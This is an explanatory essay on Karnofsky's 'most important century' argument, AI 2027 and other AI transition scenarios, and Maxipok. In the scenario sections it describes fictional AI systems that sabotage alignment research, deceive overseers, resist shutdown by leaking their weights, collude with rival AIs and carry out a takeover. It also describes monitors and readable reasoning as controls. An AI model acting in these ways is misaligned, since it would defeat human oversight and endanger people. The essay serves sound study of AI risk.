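# Why the transition to transformative AI could go very well or very badly, and why it is hard to know which actions help

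## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, chiefly by automating science and technology. Karnofsky (2021), in *The "most important century" blog post series*, argued that its arrival could make this century the most important one humanity will ever have. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he asked whether this picture was optimistic or pessimistic and answered "both and neither". He thought the same events could end very well or very badly, and that people alive now might have a huge influence on the outcome. But many of the things they could do might help or hurt, and it is hard to say which.

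Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and his posts condense several years of research there. He was using the same standard for transformative AI before he wrote the series. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes him writing in 2016 of effects "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Open Philanthropy later set up a team to examine the beliefs behind its spending on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a summary of what the team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." In his posts, Karnofsky defends the first three and leaves the fourth open. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic, where his wife is a co-founder and president. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity,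 notes in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that this gives him a large financial stake in the company's success.

### The argument in outline

The first premise concerns what Karnofsky calls PASTA, or "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines it as AI that can do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many working together, and it need not match people at anything else. Karnofsky sketched how ordinary machine learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, might produce it. Developers would train some systems to write papers and others to assess whether a paper is original or contains errors, then use those assessments to train better writing systems. "Manager" systems would divide up the work. Each system would be commercially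 worthwhile along the way, and eventually the systems together would cover every step that used to need a person.

The second premise is that such AI would set off a burst of progress. Karnofsky explains this with a toy economy in his summary of the series. Eight people have one idea each, and every idea raises the food supply by half. Food grows by a factor of 1.5⁸, or about 26, from 8 units to 205. That feeds 205 people, who have 205 ideas, and so on. Karnofsky thinks most of economic history followed this loop until a couple of centuries ago, when extra resources stopped producing extra people. In the toy economy, the 205 units would now feed the same eight people very well, and they would still have eight ideas. AI that could do research would restart the loop, because extra resources would buy more copies of the AI to work as researchers. In standard growth models, productivity would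 then head towards infinity within the century, which can only mean growth until some physical limit stops it.

The toy model leaves out a good deal, including that ideas may get harder to find and that research takes equipment as well as minds. Karnofsky thought the question of how complete the automation has to be was a more serious weak point than anything he said about the far future. By 2025 he had an estimate for the case where AI systems match human AI researchers one for one. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw about an even chance of AI then making several years' worth of progress within six to twelve months. The argument against such rapid progress is that a company with a million new researchers would still have the same number of chips for their experiments.

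The third premise is that the civilisation after this burst could be stable enough for early choices to last. Lock-in is the usual term for an arrangement of power, values or institutions becoming effectively permanent. Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* lists what kept past rulers from achieving this: they died, new generations replaced the old, governments could see only a fraction of what went on, and droughts and foreign armies struck. Advanced technology could remove most of these obstacles. Karnofsky's example, from *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, is a society of conscious people made of software, who need not age. Whoever controls their virtual world could program it to reset whenever somebody threatens to displace the ruler.

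Foreign armies are the exception, since technology gives attackers new tools too. Karnofsky answered that a lead of a few months in PASTA might equal centuries of ordinary progress and leave only one power, or that rivals might divide up space by treaty. He offered these more as possibilities than as arguments, and called this part of the series under-developed. He also thought most of his case survived without it, because even if nothing locks in, people now would have the last chance to shape the handover from a world run by humans to a world run by something else. In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, he roughly estimated that if PASTA arrives this century, there is at least a 50% chance that the century is the most important for humans in this weaker sense. He put the chance at 25% or more for the stronger sense, in which values that lock in now shape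 the galaxy for billions of years.

None of the three premises implies that the transition will go well or badly. Lock-in could keep a dictator in office forever or guarantee that no dictator ever takes office. Much depends on whose aims the AI systems serve. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend, and a system that pursues other aims is misaligned. Karnofsky imagined a system that scores well in training whenever it gains control of more electric power, and that comes to pursue electric power for its own sake. Its makers might not notice the misalignment until the system was very capable. If misaligned systems took lasting control of the world from people, that would be an AI takeover. Well-aligned systems bring a separate danger, concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else.

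Either could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have been. But Karnofsky also thought a patient and decent start could lead to a world without disease, material poverty or violence. He ranked the possible transitions from worst to best and put misaligned AI as the worst.

### Stakes and knowledge

The view that the transition to transformative AI could go very well or very badly, and that it is hard to know what helps, combines two claims. The stakes claim is that outcomes vary enormously with the details of how transformative AI arrives. The knowledge claim is that people cannot easily tell which actions improve the outcome. Either can be true without the other. A bomb disposal expert working in a crowded station faces enormous stakes but knows which wire to cut. A shopper choosing between two supermarket queues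 often has no idea which will move faster, but the wrong choice wastes only a few minutes.

A little algebra shows why the claims come apart. Suppose there are only two possible futures, a good one worth G and a bad one worth B, and the good one has probability p. The expected value of the future is the average of the two, each weighted by its probability:

pG + (1 − p)B

An action that changes p by d changes the expected value by d × (G − B). The stakes claim is about the size of G − B, and the knowledge claim is about d, especially its sign. The sign is positive if the action makes the good future more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Proving that G − B is astronomically large does not show whether d is positive or negative.

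Suppose someone thinks a project has a 55% chance of raising p by one percentage point and a 45% chance of lowering it by the same amount. On average, the project raises p by a tenth of a point. If the gap between the futures is wide enough, that is worth a great deal, despite the 45% chance of harm. If the chances were 50/50, the average change would be zero, and the project wouldn't be worth doing however wide the gap was. So high stakes are a reason to act only for someone who has at least a little knowledge of whether the action would raise or lower p.

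In 2021 Karnofsky argued that it was hard to know which actions would help, mainly because several questions were unsettled: how hard alignment would be, how soon or how suddenly transformative AI would come, and whether it would be better for governments or companies to build it. He cited an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, whose estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. People at opposite ends of that range tend to favour opposite actions. One camp's priority is to develop AI carefully and the other's is for the right country or company to develop it first, so actions that seem vital to one can seem harmful to the other. Karnofsky still listed several kinds of work that he thought were clearly worth doing. Four years later he told 80,000 Hours that there was still "this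 huge uncertainty about the sign" of work on AI (whether it helps or harms), and gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if humanity stayed reckless.

The two claims are linked, because a longer future raises the stakes and also lengthens the chain of consequences that somebody would have to foresee. Lock-in would shorten that chain, because if the shape of society becomes fixed within a few decades, a person needs to foresee consequences only up to that point. Karnofsky relied on this when he set aside earlier centuries, whose effects on the far future he called chaotic and unpredictable compared with those of actions taken close to the transition. The stronger the case for lock-in, the less hopeless the forecasting problem looks. This fits awkwardly with his pessimism about telling good actions from bad ones but doesn't contradict it, since even a few decades of fast change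 may be hard enough to predict to justify that pessimism.

### The 2021 forecast and the AI of late 2026

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He combined these figures with his odds on importance to estimate at least a one-in-three chance that this is the most important century for humans, and at least a one-in-six chance that it is the most important in a stronger, galactic sense. He relied most on his colleague Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors method, which estimates when it becomes affordable to train AI models that perform as much computation as a human brain.

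A 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues gave similar figures, but Karnofsky did not rely on it, for good reason. The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The median answer for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061. Respondents asked when all occupations would become automatable said about 2138, nearly 80 years later for what should be almost the same event. Karnofsky said that no field of experts on the subject existed, so there was no expert consensus to support or contradict his claims.

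Those dates now look late. The blogger Scott Alexander found that the biological anchors work was close on spending and the price of computing power but badly underestimated improvement in algorithms, which ran at about 200% a year, according to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), and the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Amodei wrote in June that another year or two of the same trend would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is close to what Karnofsky meant by PASTA. Outside forecasters have been less consistent. Their timelines lengthened in the second half of 2025, and then in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting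 an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, as 80,000 Hours recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. The programmer Andrej Karpathy similarly went from calling AI agents "slop" to calling them "alien tools" in two months, as Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its dates only slightly earlier.

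Faster progress makes the first premise more secure but doesn't settle whether the result will be good. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei expects humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" and thinks it is deeply unclear whether human institutions are mature enough to wield it.

### What each claim needs

The stakes claim requires that both very good and very bad outcomes are possible, and that the difference between them is large and lasting. If it didn't last, later generations could repair a bad start or squander a good one. The outcome must also still be open. *AGI and Lock-in*, from the research group Forethought, describes three possibilities. The long-run future might already be settled, for instance because moral reflection reliably drives intelligent life towards the same goal, in which case the details of the transition hardly matter. It might never settle,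 so that nobody can ever predict what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years, and the effects of the transition fade. Or many features of society could become stable in any of several forms, depending on what happens early. The paper defends this third view, which is the only one that fully supports the stakes claim. Even if the future is open, it might depend on luck rather than on anything people decide, in which case the stakes would be real but nobody could do much about them.

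The claim that it is hard to know which actions help requires that most of the actions open to people could plausibly do harm as well as good, and that there is too little evidence to say which outweighs the other. Trial and error must also be of limited use, as it would be if the transition happens quickly and only once. The claim fails if some large class of actions can be expected to help under every reasonable view of the situation. It can also hold over one span of time and fail over another. Someone may have good grounds for thinking that a safety technique will prevent accidents over the next ten years, but none for predicting its effect over a billion years.

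## How could the same events end very well or very badly?

Anyone who claims that the stakes of transformative AI are high has to explain why the way it arrives would change where the world ends up, as well as when it gets there. Karnofsky therefore begins *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* with a view he rejects, which is roughly that the details of AI's arrival don't matter much because AI will speed up science and technology, people will do the good and bad things they were going to do anyway, and everyone will reach the same future sooner.

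Four mechanisms could explain how the same events end very well or very badly. The same capability can serve good or harmful purposes. Fast progress leaves little time to notice and repair errors. Small early advantages grow into large ones. AI systems could then make the result permanent. The most detailed illustration is *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and meant as a serious forecast. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month as the company builds superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task.

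### How a small difference becomes large and lasting

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains its early systems to write code and browse the web, and the same training makes them good hackers. Their knowledge of biology could help a medical researcher or a terrorist designing a bioweapon. Safety research can also serve opposite ends. To align an AI system, researchers need to know how a neural network holds its aims and how to change them. A misaligned system needs the same knowledge to build a successor that shares its own aims. In one ending, a misaligned system called Agent-4 discovers this, hides it and builds a successor that serves Agent-4. In the other, its overseers uncover the discovery and build systems that serve people. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that Agent-4 could do most of this research openly, because aligning a successor to Agent-4 looks much like aligning it to OpenBrain's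 rules.

Societies have usually coped with dual-use technology by noticing the harm and then responding, which takes years. If AI packs centuries of progress into a few months, as Karnofsky thinks it might, there may not be time to do this. In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 at about 60 times human speed, so each copy can do two months of work in the day a committee takes to think something over. The company has about ten human researchers who have worked on aligning superhuman AI.

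Extra time helps only if people can see signs that an AI system is misaligned. A misaligned system that expects people to correct it has a reason to behave well until they no longer can. Both endings of the story contain almost the same passage about 2028, in which AI systems manage the loss of jobs so well that people are happy to be replaced, the economy grows very fast and new medicines arrive every week. Nobody living through that year could tell from the economy whether the AI was loyal or was waiting until people could no longer correct it.

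Speed can also help, since fast AI researchers could repair errors as well as make them. In the story's better ending, AI does most of the intellectual work of alignment, which would otherwise take hundreds of top researchers many years. But people first have to find an AI they can trust with the job, or at least one they can watch closely enough.

Early advantages grow because better AI speeds up further AI research. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-4 makes this research go about 70 times faster, so a two-month lead equals nearly twelve years of research at the ordinary pace. But this figure can overstate the lead because, as they also note, better algorithms eventually run into diminishing returns and then hard limits. If ordinary research would have reached those limits in five to ten years, research at 100 times the pace would reach them in about 18 to 37 days, and a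 rival two months behind would reach them two months later. So a lead matters most if its holder uses it, before the rival catches up, to gain something the rival can't later take away.

Leads may also be hard to keep. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who does not speak for the institute, rejects the idea of a single front-runner at least three months ahead of everyone else. Knowledge spreads when researchers change employers or talk at parties, when companies publish results, and when spies steal them.

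The growing advantage could also be non-military. Karnofsky imagines somebody creating billions of digital minds that promote a particular ideology and can copy themselves. He also suggests that attitudes may change more slowly than technology. A society with strong protections for animals might keep those protections through an explosion of progress, while one that cared little about animals would become technologically advanced and treat them badly. These are possibilities more than predictions, and he says it is very hard to identify a policy today that would reliably improve things after such a change.

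These outcomes would matter in the long run only if later generations couldn't undo them. *AI 2027* describes how an agreement could become permanent. Two powers that don't trust each other jointly design an AI system that puts enforcing their treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it. They then make chips that can run only this system, and both sides replace their old chips at the same pace. Once 30% of a country's chips are new, a government that broke the treaty would have to fight 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. Once most of them are new, the country's own machines would track down any secret data centre.

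A dictator could do something similar at home. Past rulers needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order or plot a coup. A ruler with loyal AI systems could do without them and have each generation of AI make the next one equally loyal.

Nobody can build either arrangement today, because both require solving alignment well enough to give a superintelligent system an aim and ensure that it keeps it. If people learn how to align AI, they will also have a way to make agreements, constitutions and tyrannies last. If a misaligned system solves alignment first, its own aims could last just as long.

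### Karnofsky's ranking of transitions

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky ranked four ways in which the world might pass from human control as it exists now to a future dominated by AI systems or digital people. From worst to best, they are:

1. **Misaligned AI.** The systems spread through space in pursuit of their own aims. They push people aside, or kill them if they get in the way.

2. **Hostile rivalry between technologically mature powers.** Here the AI systems do what people want, but the people are enemies. Whoever multiplies and expands fastest gains the most influence, so countries or coalitions race each other and may go to war. The least careful could end up outnumbering everyone else, or one person and that person's digital copies could rule much of the galaxy forever.

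3. **Negotiated settlement.** Countries see the race coming and agree on limits beforehand. Each country, or each person, might have the right to create a certain number of digital people within a certain region of space, with protections for their rights.

4. **Reflection.** The world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step. People then spend a long time deciding together what they want the future to be, a period that the philosopher Toby Ord calls the "Long Reflection".

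The worst transition differs from hostile rivalry in that the AI is misaligned. Hostile rivalry becomes a settlement if the powers reach an agreement before they start to expand. In a settlement, countries divide up the future according to what they want and how strong they are at the time, and some divisions would be far more just than others. Reflection would give countries a chance to find out that they wanted the wrong things before they acted on those wants.

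Hostile rivalry could do lasting damage even without a war. Karnofsky gives the example of companies. Even ruthless employers today have to hire people who insist on time off, but a company staffed by copies of one very productive digital person, each copied just before starting work, wouldn't have to allow any leisure. Such companies might outcompete the rest and fill most of the galaxy. He also describes a more comfortable possibility, in which companies compete just as hard but under a system of property rights, and ordinary people own the shares and spend the proceeds on nice things.

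Karnofsky allows exceptions to this order. For instance, rivalry would be worse than misaligned AI if it gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering. He also expects there are types of transition he hasn't thought of.

### A calculation with three junctures

Suppose that a good outcome needs three things to go well. The first superintelligent systems have to be aligned, rival powers have to settle their differences without a war, and whoever controls the systems has to share power. If each has an 80% chance, the chance that all three go well is

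0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

or 51%. So every step can be likely to go well while the whole is close to a coin toss.

Now suppose that people can repair half of all failures. Each juncture then goes permanently wrong only 10% of the time, and the chance of a good outcome rises to 0.9³, or about 73%. More generally, if people can repair a fraction *r* of failures, the chance of a good outcome is (0.8 + 0.2*r*)³. Without repair, raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% at just one juncture would bring the chance of a good outcome only to about 58%.

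Speed and lock-in matter so much because both lower *r*. When events move faster, people catch fewer errors in time, and lock-in reduces *r* to zero for whatever has already gone wrong.

The model's answer depends heavily on several assumptions. It assumes that the junctures are independent. If all three depended entirely on whether one government was competent, and there was an 80% chance that it was, the chance of a good outcome would be 80%. The model also assumes that all three junctures must go well. If one were enough, the chance of a good outcome would be 1 − 0.2³, or more than 99%. Finally, it assumes that each juncture either succeeds or fails, and it counts a repaired failure as a full success, though real repairs usually leave damage behind.

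Whoever builds the model also chooses the number of junctures. Someone who described the same history as ten hurdles, each with an 80% chance of being cleared, would get 11% overall. Dividing the path to a future into more steps, without raising the odds for each step, makes that future look less likely.

### AI 2027: one history, two endings

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, which does AI research better than any person. Agent-3, the older system that monitors it, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had interfered with deliberate sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover even when its work gives it no reason to. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and none of this is proof. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back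 to Agent-3. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. Worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that there is a serious chance of AI takeover. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

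The ten-member committee votes 6–4 to continue in one version and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the other. Either vote would have gone the other way if two members of the majority had changed their minds.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people, and it ensures that the committee sees only evidence for trusting it. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers huge concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and the race continues.

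Within months Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials. It persuades the American military to build up its weapons against China, while China's AI, also misaligned, urges Beijing to arm against the United States. In 2029 the two systems arrange a peace. Both countries replace their AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. They believe it will look after both peoples, but it serves the two misaligned systems. For a while, most diseases can be cured and poverty is gone. By mid-2030 people are in the way of Consensus-1's expanding factories, and it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

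In the slowdown, OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory through which half a million copies communicate, so they have to message each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask them all the same questions about their research. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they tell contradictory lies.

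That is enough for OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in ordinary English and speeds up research only 20 times instead of 70. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning, so it can't plot much without being caught. Researchers try one training method after another, check how each affects the system's reasoning, and by January 2028 have an aligned system, Safer-2.

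OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. The President restores it by making five trailing American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. DeepCent feels unable to slow down and ends up with a misaligned system. In July 2028 that system secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space, and America's AI accepts after bargaining over the size. The two build a Consensus-1 in this version too, with a public peace treaty as cover. Poverty disappears, AI systems plan a bloodless coup that leads to elections in China, and people begin settling the solar system under a world government that America controls.

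On Karnofsky's ranking, this ending is closest to a negotiated settlement, although AI systems negotiate it without consulting China. It is also less secure than it looks, because a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly give up its power or keep it forever. They expect this ending to turn out very well for most people in the long run, compared with what those people expected in 2025. Rodriguez and Cox are gloomier and summarize *AI 2027* as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

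### Does the vote decide the ending?

The two endings differ in more than the committee's decision, although the story makes it look as if two votes decide the fate of humanity. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Then they returned to the vote and asked what would most likely lead to people staying in control, rather than changing the vote and working out what followed. The slowdown ending therefore contains a different vote plus whatever else a good ending seemed to need, including a training method that works within three months and a Chinese AI willing to trade.

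If the AI were aligned, the race ending could turn out well even with the same vote. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, most of the people they have spoken to at leading AI companies don't think they will need to slow down at all. Many are arguably aiming for something like the race ending and think it will be fine because the AI won't be misaligned. If they are right, voting to continue would do little harm, and voting to slow down might only give up the lead.

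If they are wrong, slowing down may still not be enough. The MIRI response describes the race ending as the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". It argues that political leaders are unlikely to take misalignment so seriously. They are used to leading people, so they would probably ask for better oversight when they needed an AI with a different kind of mind. It predicts that a country that rolled back its models would immediately fall behind, and that if both countries stopped, enthusiasts would take the models abroad and start again there. The response also warns against selecting hard for systems that seem safe, because this can reward systems for hiding their flaws. It argues that Agent-4 would have seen the shutdown coming, partly because it would have read *AI 2027*, and would have escaped from its data centres as a precaution.

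Kokotajlo and colleagues had already conceded much of this. In an appendix they call the slowdown ending their best guess at how people could "successfully muddle through", and they list luck as the first ingredient. They admit that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment, but say they never offered it as a plan. They agree with the decision to slow down but not with many of the other choices in that ending, and they wrote it partly to get people who are more optimistic to say what success would look like. They think Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something like it, and would love to see either company sketch its own scenario in ten pages. The project's own proposal came later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*, where America and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

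This is a fair answer to the charge that *AI 2027* recommends relying on luck, but it doesn't show that the committee's vote decides the outcome. If slowing down raised the chance of a good outcome from 5% to 20%, the committee would have strong reason to vote for it, but a good outcome would still be unlikely. The two endings show how much is at stake, but not how much the vote would change the odds.

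### Closer rivals and an AI that resists

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project team helped develop a variant of the story in which Agent-4 resists being removed. In this version OpenBrain also has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind. That was closer to the real industry at the time, when several companies were competing for the lead. The smaller changes are that alignment is slightly easier, the American government is somewhat more competent, and AI systems make more use of persuasion.

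Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and then allies with DeepCent's AI. The President eventually orders the shutdown, much as OpenBrain's leaders do in the original slowdown. This time Agent-4 leaks its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computing power can run it. It tells dozens of governments that America shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance, and over a dozen start using it.

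Iran attacks a data centre with drones, and Russia and China hint at a nuclear response if America continues. The AI systems then negotiate a deal that gives half of space to DeepCent's AI, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to Elaris's aligned system, which acts on behalf of America and its allies. People survive and eventually settle other galaxies, but they have lost three-quarters of what they might have had.

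Shutting down Agent-4 leads to two quite different futures, depending on whether Agent-4 has prepared for it. Closer competition has mixed effects. Under pressure to release a product, NeuroMorph puts out a system that removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. But because there are several companies, one has a more trustworthy system available when Agent-4 has to be shut down. In the original scenario, OpenBrain had to build one while its lead shrank.

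### Five more scenarios

All of these stories assume that AI progress is very fast. By contrast, *The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios that differ in how fast AI advances and in how few organisations control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings. The full stories, in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), range from a plateau in AI capabilities to a rapid takeoff driven by AI that improves itself.

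In the plateau scenario, progress slows and the leading company bets on one last training run, with five times the computing power used for any public model. If the results are disappointing, investors pull out, but the slower pace gives people time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is a cheap and useful tool like any other. If the run succeeds, a competitor soon releases an equally good model with safeguards against misuse, which anyone can download. By December 2027 a group of researchers has broken the safeguards. Criminals use the model to attack businesses and local governments, and nobody can recall it.

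This ending depends on a fact about technology, and surprisingly, the failed training run leads to the better world. In the scenario about corporate power, nothing technical has to differ between the two versions. Three American companies control roughly 85% of the market for advanced AI in both. In one version, AI agents do about 40% of the cognitive work in the American economy by 2029, which makes many goods much cheaper and leaves many graduates unemployed. In the other, the companies threaten to withdraw their services from Europe over a data protection law. The European Union weakens the law, and the companies then use the same threat against American states. The versions differ in whether the companies exploit the leverage they have in both. Neither ending is wonderful or catastrophic, though people disagree about whether such middling outcomes are likely to last.

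The scenario about diplomacy begins with an accident in which an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams, before the authorities shut it down. The scare leads to joint safety research, and later America and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more powerful models to the public. In the good ending, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems and later solve the problem of systems that scheme against their makers. Dozens of countries then sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI, taxes it at 25% and shares the revenue between them. In the bad ending, companies adopt a training method that improves performance but stops most systems from reasoning in language that people can read. The ban on releasing models makes this worse, because academics and foreign safety institutes can't study the systems they are trying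 to make safe.

Readable reasoning makes much of the difference here, as it does in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain recovers by building a system whose reasoning people can follow. The two groups of writers made different assumptions about speed and politics, but both gave readable reasoning a central role. Their agreement is some reason to take the idea seriously, though they may have been reading the same research.

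When the ending depends on a decision, as with the committee's vote or the companies' threats, somebody could have argued for the other choice. Persuasion can't change the result of a training run, so people can only prepare for both possibilities.

### What a scenario can show

A detailed story can show that AI takeover or a peaceful transition is possible by describing a path where each step follows from the last and nobody has to behave absurdly. It doesn't show how likely that path is.

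Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* was "our best guess at each moment" of the most likely continuation. But a sequence of likely steps can itself be unlikely. If ten steps each have a 70% chance, the chance that all of them happen is about 3%. The ending can still be likely, because many other sequences might lead to it. A scenario describes one way an AI takeover could happen, and the chance of a takeover is the sum over all the ways.

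A story that always takes the most likely next step also leaves out surprises. As the MIRI response points out, wars, tariffs and scandals are each unlikely in any given month, but some are bound to happen. On balance, such surprises would slow AI down, so the response puts the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the most likely single story but around 2030 or 2031 in the median one. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the advances of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. They also compare guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than the best people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

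Counting good and bad endings can't tell anyone the odds of a good outcome. The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios partly to be varied and thought-provoking, and it deliberately gave each one two endings. Where a story branches is also a choice. *AI 2027* branches at a vote in October 2027, after Agent-4 exists, so the future seems to depend on a few powerful people at the last minute. If it had branched months earlier, when OpenBrain gave its systems a way of thinking that people couldn't read, the future would have seemed to depend on an engineering decision. In the variant with rival companies, the deal between the AI systems could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war. The story follows the version where the deal holds largely because that was easier to work out.

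The detail is still useful because it gives critics something definite to attack. A vague warning that AI might escape human control wouldn't have prompted anyone to ask why Agent-4 waits for the committee to vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues also ran many tabletop exercises, in which people play out the transition, and say the exercises forced them to be more concrete than usual. The MIRI response asks Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how the games ended. The statistics would depend on the rules and the players, but would cover many endings that nobody had chosen in advance.

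## Do the likely futures fall into two extremes?

The transition to transformative AI might have only very good and very bad endings, or it might also have a range of endings in between. The two original endings of *AI 2027* are close to the extremes, but the variant in which people keep only a quarter of space falls between them. If such middling endings are rare, anyone who wants to help can focus on avoiding the very bad ones. If they are common, it is also worth turning a fair future into a better one, and the two aims can conflict.

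### Maxipok and Dichotomy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the single aim in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He estimated that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at a time, there is room for about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. The figure becomes vastly larger with space settlement and digital minds. So he proposed a rule he called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

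But the size of the future can't justify this rule by itself. If so many lives are at stake, making all of them 1% better is worth about as much as cutting the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Nick Beckstead raised a similar objection with Bostrom in 2013. Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He accepted that the concept would be less useful if the scenarios varied continuously.

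Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against Dichotomy, its name for the thesis that likely futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless, with little between. The exact version is about how much difference intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe. On this thesis, the probability distribution of that difference has two sharp peaks, one near zero and one at some high value, and nothing anyone does can move an outcome outside them.

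Maxipok follows from Dichotomy if people can shift probability from the low peak to the high one and differences within each peak are tiny compared with the gap between them. MacAskill and Assadi grant both assumptions. If Dichotomy is also true, an action could do a great deal of good only by making catastrophe less likely.

One could defend the rule without Dichotomy by arguing that only extinction has permanent effects, while dictatorships, wars and changes in values all fade eventually. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this supports a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. That rule gives no reason to work on AI alignment, because a misaligned AI that killed everyone would be such a civilisation. They also think that many outcomes other than extinction could be permanent, because lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

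### Splitting an action's value in two

To show how Maxipok can go wrong, MacAskill and Assadi compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which the person simply wastes the time or money. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person does x. Kx is the expected value of the future if the person does x and no catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value of doing x is Px × Kx. Subtracting Pb × Kb and rearranging gives

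change in expected value = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The term before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The term after it is the trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

In their example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Setting the value of the baseline future at 1, Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95:

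(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Anyone following Maxipok would choose the world government, and the expected value of the future would fall by 4% of the baseline future's value.

The result depends on the numbers. If the risk of extinction without a world government were 6%, the expected value without one would be 0.94, slightly below the world government's 0.95. The example shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but not how often it does.

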